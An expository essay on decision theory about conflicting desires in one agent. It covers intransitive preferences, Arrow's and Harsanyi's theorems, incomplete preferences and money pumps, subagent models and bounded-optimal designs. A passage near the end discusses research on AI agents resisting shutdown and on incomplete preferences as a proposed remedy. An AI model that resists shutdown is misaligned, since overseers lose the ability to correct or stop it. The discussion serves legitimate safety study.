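Some people may really choose this way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot represent many of people's actual preferences, because a utility function requires transitivity. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, presented in pairs. One was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Like the dishes in the canteen, each came first on one criterion, second on another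 and last on the remaining one.

Seventeen of the students (27%) gave circular answers, all in the direction that majority rule among the criteria would predict. The other 45 gave transitive answers, including 21 who followed the order of intelligence and 12 who followed the order of looks.

The shared direction looks like strong evidence that the seventeen were counting criteria, but chance could produce it too. Altogether, 39 students chose the very intelligent candidate over the very good-looking one, 57 chose the very good-looking one over the rich one, and 33 chose the rich one over the very intelligent one. Suppose every student had answered each question at random, with those proportions as the odds. The expected number going round in this direction would be

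$$62\times\frac{39}{62}\times\frac{57}{62}\times\frac{33}{62}\approx 19,$$

and only about one student would go round the other way. That is very close to what May found. With one answer per pair, the experiment can't separate a student with settled cyclical preferences from one who was unsure about all three comparisons. An experimenter would have to put the same choices to the same people many times.

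### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority rule is simply a bad rule, and a better one would turn any set of rankings into a single ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do this for three or more options while meeting five conditions that look quite modest. Applied to one person's desires, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the desires supply. Three dishes can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so with three desires it must handle $13^3=2{,}197$ combinations.
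- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every desire ranks one dish above another, the overall ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no desire whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other desires favour.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two dishes depends only on how the desires rank those two.

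Majority rule meets every condition except ordering. Another voting method, the Borda count, always produces an ordering but violates independence. It gives each dish three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. In the canteen, all three dishes tie on six. If the soup becomes more expensive than the pie but stays cheaper than the fish, the pie gets seven points, the fish six and the soup five. The pie now ranks above the fish, although neither dish has changed.

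May applied Arrow's theorem to individuals and concluded that we should expect intransitive preferences when a person's criteria conflict. Ulrich Krause and Ian Steedman returned to the idea in a 1986 essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) examines the common view that rational choice raises far fewer problems for individuals than for groups. On that view, a person's choices reflect her underlying values, and if they satisfy certain axioms, we can interpret her as maximising expected utility. But the axioms describe a ranking she already has. If she must first build that ranking from several desires, she faces the same kind of problem as a committee.

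### Which conditions suit a single person

Arrow's conditions were meant for societies, and some of them make more sense there than inside one head.

Ordering is easier to defend for a person than for a group. The economist James Buchanan complained that Arrow had applied a standard of individual rationality to groups, which needn't meet it. That complaint doesn't apply when the "group" is one person's desires. The teacher in the previous section, who cannot rank his two jobs, gives a different reason to doubt that the ranking must be complete. But weakening Ordering slightly doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Allan Gibbard: if a rule keeps strict preference transitive, lets indifference be intransitive and satisfies Arrow's other conditions, it gives power to an oligarchy, each of whose members can veto any strict preference. If taste, health and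 price all had a veto, the diner would be indifferent between all three dishes, because her desires disagree about every pair.

Weak Pareto also seems reasonable if the list of desires is complete. If the fish were tastier, healthier and cheaper than the pie, it would be odd for her to prefer the pie, unless she also cared about something else, such as not offending the cook.

Non-dictatorship loses much of its original appeal when applied to desires. Ignoring the preferences of every citizen but one is unfair to the others, but it isn't clear that anyone can be unfair to a desire. The better objection to a dictatorial desire is that it makes a person insensitive to how much is at stake for their other desires. If health always prevailed, the smallest gain in health would outweigh any amount of pleasure or money. Someone might reasonably accept such a rule when deciding whether to drink alcohol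 but find it absurd when choosing lunch.

In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley rejected unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings, for moral values. She argued partly that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank the same options in only one way, so a rule need not handle other rankings it might have given. This also holds for price, since a wish to save money always favours the cheaper dish. The argument is less convincing for tastes, because the diner may go off pie after one bad experience and a useful rule should still work the next day. There are also versions of Arrow's theorem for a single fixed set of rankings, so Hurley's point may not remove the difficulty entirely.

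A milder restriction may be enough. In *Plural identities and preference formation*, Binder (2014) studies a person whose identities each leave some options unranked. Under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one identity dictates the overall ranking, and the options it leaves unranked stay unranked. If the person spreads power a little more evenly among her identities, she cannot always avoid cycles. Requiring some minimal consistency among the identities makes a coherent overall preference possible again.

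For a single person, independence is the hardest condition to accept, at least in a framework that contains only rankings. If the diner slightly prefers the fish to the soup for her health but hugely prefers the pie to either for its taste, she would ordinarily take that difference in strength into account. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The diner is combining only her own desires, so she needs some other reason to ignore how strong they are.

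### Comparing strengths

Suppose she scores each dish on each count and adds the scores:

| | Pie | Fish | Soup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Taste | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Health | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Price | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | 13 | 10 | 11 |

Each row gives the same ranking as before, but the sums put the pie first, the soup second and the fish third. Ranking by sums can't produce a cycle, because if one sum is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is also larger than the third.

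Gambles can give meaning to the gaps between scores within a single desire. If only taste mattered, a score of 4 for the fish would mean that she is indifferent between having the fish for certain and having a 40% chance of the pie and a 60% chance of the soup. But adding the rows also assumes that one point of taste is worth as much as one point of health, and gambles judged by taste alone cannot show that.

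The result depends heavily on this second requirement. Multiplying the health scores by a positive number $w$ changes neither the health ranking nor the relative sizes of its gaps, but the totals become 13 for the pie, $4+6w$ for the fish and $6+5w$ for the soup. The pie wins if $w$ is below 1.4, the soup wins if $w$ is between 1.4 and 2, and the fish wins if $w$ is above 2. So each dish can come first, depending on how much health counts relative to the rest. The economist Amartya Sen proved the general point for societies, showing that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare strengths between people.

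The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative to adding called median grading, in which each option's overall grade is the middle one of the grades it receives. This needs a shared scale of grades, such as "poor", "acceptable" and "good", but the steps between them don't need to be equal. If we treat the diner's scores as grades, the medians are 3 for the pie, 4 for the fish and 5 for the soup, so the soup now wins and the pie comes last. Comparing strengths removes the cycle, but it doesn't by itself determine which dish she should order.

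### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding. He considered preferences between gambles as well as certain outcomes. Translated from people to desires, his theorem makes three assumptions. Each desire ranks gambles by expected utility, which means by the average of the utilities of their outcomes, weighted by probability. The person's overall preferences do the same. And the overall preferences respect agreement: if every desire is indifferent between two gambles, so is she, and if some desires favour a gamble and none opposes it, she favours it too. It follows that her overall utility is, up to a constant, a weighted sum:

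$$U(x)=w_1u_1(x)+w_2u_2(x)+\dots+w_nu_n(x)$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the utilities that represent her desires, and the $w$'s are positive weights.

One objection to the theorem is weaker when it is applied to one person's desires than to the members of a society. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if only one of two people can have a benefit, we may prefer to toss a coin even if we don't mind who gets it, because the coin gives both a fair chance. Expected utility theory rules this preference out. But if a desire has no claim to fair treatment, the diner has no such reason to toss a coin between pie and fish.

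Other assumptions of the theorem seem less plausible when it is applied to the desires of one person. It is implausible that a craving for pie has preferences between gambles, let alone ones that obey the axioms of expected utility. The theorem also requires the same probabilities for every desire. If an agent has parts that form their own expectations, those parts may agree for incompatible reasons. One part might favour a restaurant because it expects huge portions, and another because it expects a tiny bill, even though any restaurant with huge portions charges a lot. Their agreement is then poor evidence that the restaurant is a good choice.

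Even if we grant all the assumptions, the theorem shows only that weights exist, not what they should be. An observer could work them out from the person's overall preferences, but that helps the person only if she already has those preferences. She can still get some guidance from easy cases. If she would pay two pounds more for a tastier lunch but not ten, she knows roughly what the difference in taste is worth to her, and can use this in harder choices.

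### What could make strengths comparable

Money is one common measure, but its usefulness depends on the person having already made some trade-offs. Felt intensity is another candidate. Because one person feels both desires, comparing them doesn't require looking into someone else's mind. But intensity is a bad guide to importance, since a craving for a cigarette can feel far stronger than a wish to be alive at eighty.

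A better basis for comparing two desires would be a further aim that both serve. An animal's needs for food and water both matter to its survival, so a biologist could in principle measure each by how much a mouthful or a sip improves the animal's chances. The diner, too, may want to save money partly so that she can buy meals later. When desires share an aim, there can be a fact about which is stronger in the sense that matters, even if the agent doesn't know it.

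Many human desires don't have an obvious common purpose. The teacher could say that his salary and his loyalty to his class both contribute to a good life, but he would still have to decide how much each contributes, which is the question he started with. It is easier to imagine comparing two desires when the same person has both, but that doesn't guarantee they can be compared.

### The conflict that remains

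The sums are 13, 10 and 11, so the diner orders the pie. She still wants to eat well and save money, and the fish is healthier and the soup cheaper, so her desires still conflict even though her preferences no longer form a cycle.

Even under majority rule, conflicting desires don't always produce a cycle. If the soup becomes more expensive than the pie, majority rule puts the pie first, the fish second and the soup third, although her desires still conflict over every pair. Three desires can each rank the three dishes in six ways without ties, and only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be about 6%.

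Two desires can also produce a cycle, without any vote. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She likes sweet coffee and also wants to eat less sugar. If she chooses the sweeter coffee when she can taste a difference and the one with less sugar when she can't, she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Assigning each lump a fixed harm to health and a fixed benefit in sweetness would remove the cycle without changing either of her aims.

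So the money pump is an argument against certain ways of combining desires, and it doesn't affect the claim that conflicting desires are rationally permissible. Arrow's theorem does bear on conflict itself. When desires disagree, their rankings alone don't contain enough information for a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions, so an agent needs to know more than the rankings. Harsanyi's theorem describes how she could use that further information. If the strengths of her desires are comparable and adding them takes no effort, she can act on a single objective in which every desire still counts. An agent whose desires keep competing must therefore lack a common measure, find the adding too demanding, or gain something from the competition.

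## Leaving a conflict unresolved without being exploited

The teacher who can't decide whether to leave his job has no common measure for loyalty and comfort, so he can't add them up, but he can still compare some options. A pay cut at his present school would make him less comfortable and do nothing for his pupils, so he has no reason to want one. The unanimity rule applies the same test to every pair of options: an agent prefers X to Y exactly when none of its parts (subagents or simply desires) ranks X lower than Y and at least one ranks X higher.

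Suppose the teacher scores three options separately for how good they are for his pupils and for his own comfort:

| | Pupils | Comfort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present post | 8 | 3 |
| Present post on lower pay | 8 | 2 |
| New post | 1 | 9 |

He prefers the present post to the same post on lower pay. The new post is unranked against both, because it is worse for his pupils and better for his comfort. So his preferences are incomplete, but they can't form a cycle as the diner's did. Each step in a cycle would have to raise at least one score and lower none, so the option he started from would have to score higher when he returned to it, which is impossible because it is the same option.

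Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them equal. If he ranked the new post equal to both the present post and the lower-paid one, he would have to think the pay cut made no difference. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them with no preference, whereas adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot.

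### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent the teacher's preferences, but a set of them can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved this for preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If $p$ and $q$ are lotteries and $U$ is the set of utility functions, the agent likes $p$ at least as much as $q$ exactly when

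$$\mathbb{E}_p[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[u]\quad\text{for every } u \text{ in } U,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the expected utility of $p$ according to $u$. This is the unanimity rule with each function acting as one part.

The theorem assumes that preferences are transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity means that a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. These are the standard axioms of expected utility without completeness. If the preferences are also complete, a single utility function is enough. The theorem also places a technical condition on the set of prizes that any finite set satisfies.

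Aumann had already developed a theory without that assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He looked for a single function that agrees with all of a person's preferences. The sum of the teacher's scores is one such function, and it gives his present post 11 and the other two options 10 each. But someone who saw only these totals would wrongly conclude that the teacher prefers his present post to the new one. Dubra and colleagues avoid this by keeping the whole set of functions, so the gaps in his preferences remain visible.

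The set is not quite unique. If we add a third part that gives pupils and comfort equal weight, it will agree whenever the first two do, so his preferences stay the same. This makes the theorem weak evidence for subagents. It shows that an agent with incomplete preferences behaves *as if* several parts had to agree, but we can't tell from its behaviour how many parts there are, or whether it has any.

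### Levi on choosing before the conflict is settled

The teacher has to do something even if his values remain in conflict. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi defended choosing without resolving the conflict, which he compared to suspending judgement between rival hypotheses. A person can act without having decided how to weigh his values, just as a scientist can act without having decided which hypothesis is true. His choice doesn't show that he has secretly ranked the options.

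Levi still thought that some options were ruled out. He called an option admissible if it is best by at least one standard the person hasn't rejected, and he counted weighted compromises between the conflicting values among these standards. If several options are admissible, the person may choose between them on further grounds, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome.

This is stricter than applying the unanimity rule to the options one pair at a time. Suppose the teacher could also go part-time, which scores 4 for pupils and 5 for comfort. Neither the present post nor the new post beats the part-time post on both counts, so pairwise comparison doesn't rule it out. But no weighting makes it the best of the three, because tossing a coin between the other two posts would give average scores of 4.5 and 6, which are better on both counts. A part-time post scoring 6 and 7 would be admissible,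 because it comes first when both values have equal weight.

### Two ways to avoid a loss

The standard argument against incomplete preferences uses an option A, a slightly worse version called A-minus, and an option B that is unranked against both. Thornley credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book on money pumps. For the teacher, it might go like this:

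1. He has his present post (A) and receives an offer of the new one (B). He doesn't prefer to stay, so he may accept.
2. His old school then offers him his former job on lower pay (A-minus). He doesn't prefer to remain in the new post, so he may go back.

He now has his old job on lower pay, although he could have kept it on full pay. If he knew about both offers from the start, this looks foolish.

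The argument is weaker than the money pump against the diner, because the teacher could have refused either of these moves without acting against any of his preferences. But this does not explain how he can reliably avoid the loss without first ranking the two jobs.

Thornley suggests that someone in this position remember the options he has turned down and never choose anything he likes less than one of them. If he gives up his present job for a new one, he can stay in the new job or move to something else, but he can't return to the old job at lower pay.

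This policy won't force him to act against his preferences later, as long as his strict preferences are transitive and he looks ahead. Suppose he has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would force him to act against his preferences only if it ruled out B as worse than A and left him with C, which he likes even less than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything he could still get would be worse than A, so if he had looked ahead, he would have kept A.

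That reasoning assumes he knows what offers are coming and can predict his own later choices. If he resigns and the new post unexpectedly disappears, he may have nothing better than his old job at lower pay. Thornley would blame that loss on his lack of information, not his preferences. The policy also requires memory and makes his choices depend on his history. A colleague with identical preferences who never held the full-pay post would be free to take the lower-paid one.

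The other remedy is to stay put unless a move is unanimously favoured. The teacher then refuses the new post at the first step, so he never reaches the second. To follow this rule, he only has to know what he has now, but he can miss out on gains. Suppose the old school would pay a bonus to anyone who came back after a term elsewhere. He prefers his old job with the bonus to his old job without it, but he can get the bonus only by first taking the new post, which he refuses. Where he ends up also depends heavily on where he starts. If he had begun in the new post, the same rule would have kept him there.

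### Wentworth's committee

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) bases a general account of agents on the rule of staying put. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and pepperoni with mushrooms to either alone, but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit her by offering swaps, but no utility function describes her, since she isn't indifferent between the two toppings.

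A committee of two would make the same choices if one member cared only about having pepperoni, the other cared only about having mushrooms, and each could veto a swap. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is the fewest scales on which the options can be ranked so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it is higher on every scale. The order dimension is two for the pizzas and is always finite when there are finitely many options.

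His main real-world example is a financial market. Even if nobody can make a sure profit in it, a market need not act like a single investor with a utility function, because the traders' total holdings depend on how wealth is divided among them, and that depends on past prices. If grain becomes expensive and then cheap again, traders who sold at the peak are richer than before. Together, the traders may now hold a different mixture of assets even though prices are back where they started. No trade will restore the old division of wealth, because the traders who gained would refuse it.

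Wentworth uses the same idea to explain path-dependence, where an agent's preferences vary with how it reached its present situation. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't exchange one for the other, so she has no preference between them, and a committee can represent the preferences that remain.

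He suggests that people may behave roughly like such committees, which would support the idea that human minds contain competing subagents. Some people's choices fit, such as those of the teacher who stays in whichever job he has. But a smoker who wants not to smoke and lights up anyway isn't acting with unanimous consent. When a reader raised weakness of will in the comments on the essay, another answered that the committee need only include the parts strong enough to block a particular decision. That lets the model account for the smoker, but unless we can tell in advance which parts will be strong enough, the model could fit almost any behaviour.

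### Why the parts might make a deal

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, who recounts one of their conversations in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, had persuaded him that traders who can sign contracts have reason to fill the gaps in the market's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, apply the argument to two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Three of their toppings have these utilities:

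| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that David and John start half of their evenings with a mushroom pizza, which they can swap only for anchovy, and the other half with an anchovy pizza, which they can swap only for pepperoni. If they keep both vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

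The agreement can fail if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Suppose the mushroom evenings are only a quarter of the total. With vetoes, David averages 2.5 and John 1.25. If both gave up their vetoes, John would average 2.5 but David would fall to 2.25, so David would refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at the signing gives David a one-in-three chance of losing his. Before the draw, the chance of eating anchovy on any evening is still three quarters, but the other quarter now goes to pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average becomes $0.75\times3+0.25\times2=2.75$, and John's becomes $0.75\times1+0.25\times3=1.5$. Each expects to gain 0.25.

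They claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A and ranks neither against some third option C. The teacher's three options fit this pattern. If the preferences contain no such trio, treating any remaining unranked pairs as ties produces a utility function. So an agent that keeps making profitable agreements should end up maximising utility.

This partly solves the problem of comparing desires. Each friend compares only his own prospects with and without the deal, so doubling all of John's numbers would change nothing. But they still have to decide how to share the gain. In the second example, both would benefit if David's chance of losing his veto were anywhere between one sixth and two thirds, but David wants it to be low and John wants it to be high.

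### What the deal requires

The calculation assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If David thought anchovy evenings were far more common than John did, they might not find odds that suited both, though Wentworth and Lorell note that the two could perhaps bet on their disagreement. The offers must also have some chance of arising, because David's promise is worth nothing to John if nobody ever lets them swap anchovy for pepperoni.

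The agreement must also be binding. Otherwise, David does better by signing and then vetoing pepperoni anyway, and John would be unwise to sign if he expected that. Drawing up the agreement may take more effort than it saves. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an economics result implying that two people with private information can't always reach bargains that would benefit both.

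Wentworth and Lorell also raise a difficulty with their own example. The friends consider only the current pizza when they decide whether to swap, yet they look far ahead when they sign the agreement. This combination would be odd in two people, but it makes sense if someone else sets up the agreement. A designer could shape an agent's preferences before it starts trading, and they suggest that evolution or the training of an AI system could do the same. This matters for desires within one person, because a craving can't sign an agreement. The nearest equivalent is probably a resolution or habit that follows one desire on some occasions and another on others.

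As with the diner, a single ranking doesn't end the conflict, since David still wants anchovy on the evenings when he has to accept pepperoni. The argument therefore counts against incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that a well-designed agent's parts would agree.

### Thornley's argument and the replies

Thornley looked beyond the teacher's trades and argued that none of the theorems cited by AI safety researchers shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Many researchers in the field had concluded from these theorems that advanced artificial agents would have to maximise expected utility.

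The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four axioms, including completeness. It doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show how a set of bets can guarantee someone a loss, but they concern how confident she should be rather than what she should prefer.

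A critic in the comments replied with a short theorem. If an agent can always name the price it would pay to switch from one situation to another, and nobody can profit by trading it through a series of situations back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. He thought this was plainly a coherence theorem, though he noted that it assumes completeness by requiring that the agent can always name a price. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only cycles and doesn't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. By the end, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left out an assumption.

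Thornley replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that John and David lose out because they judge each swap separately. He proposed that an agent consider whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence if another available one is at least as good for every part of the agent and better for at least one, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. He called this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. The rule would stop the teacher from returning on lower pay and would let him take the new post in order to come back for the bonus.

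Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will be available. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If taking the new post gives the teacher an even chance of a later offer to return with the bonus, he can work out what he would do in each case and compare that gamble with staying. If he doesn't foresee the later offer, he may miss it, but he won't notice a loss that would prompt him to change his preferences.

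This is a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences are irrational or that a thoughtful agent would have to abandon them, but it is less convincing when a designer knows more than the agent. Thornley accepts that such a designer could sometimes improve a short-sighted agent's results by completing its preferences in advance, though he adds that whether this helps depends on which offers are most likely.

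### Gambles between unranked options

Uncertainty creates another problem. Suppose staying gives the teacher A for certain, and moving gives him an equal chance of A-plus or B. A reader in the same discussion argued that staying must be a mistake, because moving turns out either better than staying or unranked against it. The general principle would be to prefer one gamble to another if it turns out better in some cases and unranked in the rest.

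The principle sounds harmless, but Thornley pointed out that it leads to a cycle. Let A-plus and B-plus be slightly improved versions of A and B, let A-minus and B-minus be slightly worse versions, and let every version of A be unranked against every version of B. Then, for a single toss of a coin:

1. B for certain beats B-minus on heads and A-plus on tails.
2. That gamble beats A for certain.
3. A for certain beats A-minus on heads and B-plus on tails.
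4. That gamble beats B for certain.

In each comparison, one side of the coin gives a better result and the other side gives an unranked one. So anyone who follows the principle prefers B to something that is indirectly preferred to B.

Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, finds a similar conflict with a weaker principle, that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, would give up a closely related principle. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the Fabergé egg and which holds the wedding album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin fell, the contents of the two boxes are unranked. But the left box offers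 the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar, and Francis and Gustafsson argue that you must therefore prefer it.

Using the set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion, since every function assigns the left box a higher average. An agent can therefore keep transitive preferences and leave the egg and the album unranked, but must accept that the left box is the better choice even though its contents may not be better than the right box's once both are open.

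### Whether the gaps last

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formally defends Thornley's position. It adapts a rule that *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proposed for agents with incomplete preferences. In Petersen's version, the agent may follow any plan it currently finds acceptable, unless that plan was already worse than another plan it currently finds acceptable. Petersen proved that an agent that plans ahead in this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he extended the result to choices under uncertainty.

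Petersen then asked whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. He imagined a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water five metres away in the other direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. He also considered agents that face choices they hadn't imagined. Their preferences don't become any more complete unless new options appear, and even then there is a limit to how much more complete they can become.

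A reader objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this only moves the completion to the start, when the agent picks its plan. The objection is fair for a single journey, since an observer who saw the mule walk once couldn't tell whether it had a gap in its preferences or preferred hay. Many choices would reveal the difference. A mule that ranked hay and water equally would give up a little for a better chance of getting slightly better hay instead of water, while a mule with a gap between them might refuse to give up anything.

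That refusal is why the dispute matters to people who work on AI safety. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will be useful without resisting shutdown. An agent with the right gap in its preferences would have no reason to spend resources influencing whether someone switches it off. But in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley acknowledged a serious weakness. An agent that doesn't prefer either of two options may not mind acquiring a preference between them, because it already finds the choices it would then make acceptable. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore be safe from exploitation and still have no reason to keep them incomplete.

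## Why the best limited decision-maker may contain parts that disagree

Unlike the teacher weighing loyalty against comfort, an animal choosing between food and safety has a common measure for the two, because both affect how many offspring it will leave. A brain that knew how much danger a meal was worth could work out one total for each action and choose the action with the highest total. If the animal's parts still disagree, it may be because working out the totals takes too much computation.

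Neurons use energy, the fibres between them take up room, and an animal that decides too slowly may be caught by a predator. Assuming natural physiological limits, Livnat and Pippenger proved that an optimal system can contain conflicting agents. They call these agents "selfish", although the system as a whole has a single purpose, and they concluded that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective.

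This is surprising because people usually explain a quarrel inside a group by its members' separate interests. For example, two partners in a firm might argue because each wants a bigger share of the profit. According to the theorem, a designer who cared only about the firm's total profit might still end up with partners who argue. The theorem shows that an optimal system can contain conflict, but not that every optimal system does.

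Other models assume the competition from the start. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, treat the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among systems with different tasks. Each system has private information about how much it needs, and the systems compete. The model shows how a coordinator should respond to competing demands, but not why a brain with one purpose would have them. Other explanations don't depend on how much computation a choice requires. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, argue that loosely connected modules withstand harmful mutations better, and *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) attributes gains in learning to separate modules.

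### An animal that weighs food against danger

A hypothetical animal, far simpler than any with a brain, can illustrate how opposed parts might produce good choices. One part detects food and sends a number F for its value. Another detects danger and sends a number D for its harm. A comparator makes the animal eat if F exceeds D and flee otherwise. Both numbers are in the same units, so eating changes the animal's prospects by F − D, and fleeing leaves them unchanged.

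With F = 4 and D = 3, the animal eats and gains 1. With F = 4 and D = 6, it flees and avoids a loss of 2. Both choices are optimal, yet the two parts push in opposite directions each time, because a higher F can only tip the animal towards eating and a higher D can only tip it towards fleeing.

So opposition between parts doesn't have to cause bad choices. But the example doesn't show that the opposition is needed, because a second animal could subtract D from F in one place, eat whenever the result was positive, and behave exactly like the first. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an agent function, which specifies what the agent does after any sequence of perceptions, from an agent program, which generates those actions. The two animals have the same function but different programs.

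Conflict between parts is a fact about the program, so we can't always detect it by watching what an animal does. Natural selection can favour one of two programs with the same function only if they differ in some other way, such as how much energy they use. Limited machinery also rules out some functions, because it can't run any program that would produce them. The best remaining function may need a program with opposed parts.

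### Whether the parts want anything

The main objection is that the food part only outputs a quantity. Calling its signal a desire to eat adds nothing to the description of the circuit. An accountant subtracts costs from revenue, but nobody thinks the two columns conflict. If every subtraction counted as conflict, it would be trivial to say that good decision-makers contain conflict.

The objection is right about this animal. The food part does meet the definition of a subagent, since it influences the action and we can describe it as promoting meals. But we could say much the same about the revenue column, so the definition is easy to meet.

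For a more demanding test, suppose the animal is rewired so that the food part receives D before it sends its own number, and that F is 4 and D is 6. If the part still sends 4, it is just a gauge. If it lowers its signal to help the animal avoid a bad meal, it serves the same purpose as the whole animal. If it sends 7 so that the animal eats, it promotes eating even though this is bad for the animal, and can fairly be called "selfish". Only the part that sends 7 does whatever will bring about the meal, which is how a desire should behave under the action-based theory.

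A designer who wanted the animal to do well wouldn't choose a part like that for this circuit, since the exaggeration leaves the animal 2 worse off. So the strongest kind of conflict is the hardest to derive from a single purpose. The opposition between F and D is easy to derive, but it may be only arithmetic.

Human desires sometimes look more like the part that exaggerates. A smoker's craving registers how pleasant a cigarette would be, but it also keeps bringing his attention back to the packet, and he may find himself thinking of reasons why today is an exception. If he thinks of more reasons when he has a good argument against smoking, something in him is responding to the opposition, which a gauge can't do. So the objection may work against the invented animal but not against every conflict in people.

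### What a limit on the circuit changes

The animal described so far has no resource limits. Suppose instead that each part sees only its own quantity, and that its wire to the place where the animal decides carries only a single yes-or-no signal. F and D vary independently, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from one to six. An animal that could compare the numbers exactly would gain about 0.97 per encounter on average.

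An animal with two wires can use them in three ways. If both come from the food part, the animal gets no information about the danger, and its best rule is to eat when F is at least 4, for an average gain of 0.75. If both come from the danger part, its best rule is to eat when D is at most 3, which also gives an average gain of 0.75.

The remaining possibility is one wire from each part. The food part signals for eating when F is at least 3, the danger part signals for fleeing when D is at least 5, and the animal eats if it gets the first signal without the second. It then eats in 16 of the 36 possible combinations. In those cases F averages 4.5 and D averages 2.5, so its average gain over all encounters is

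$$\frac{16}{36}\times(4.5-2.5)=\frac{32}{36}\approx 0.89.$$

No way of using two wires does better. The best design therefore has two parts, and in eight of the 36 combinations they signal for incompatible actions. Designs that avoid this conflict by using only one part's signal do worse, even though the designer cared only about F − D. This example shows how a single purpose and a limit can together favour a divided design, though it isn't Livnat and Pippenger's proof.

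One other design does equally well. The food part signals when F is at least 5, the danger part signals when D is at least 3, and the animal flees only if it gets the danger signal without the food signal. In the first design the danger part wins every clash, and in the second the food part does. So even if one part always wins, its quantity may not matter more to the animal.

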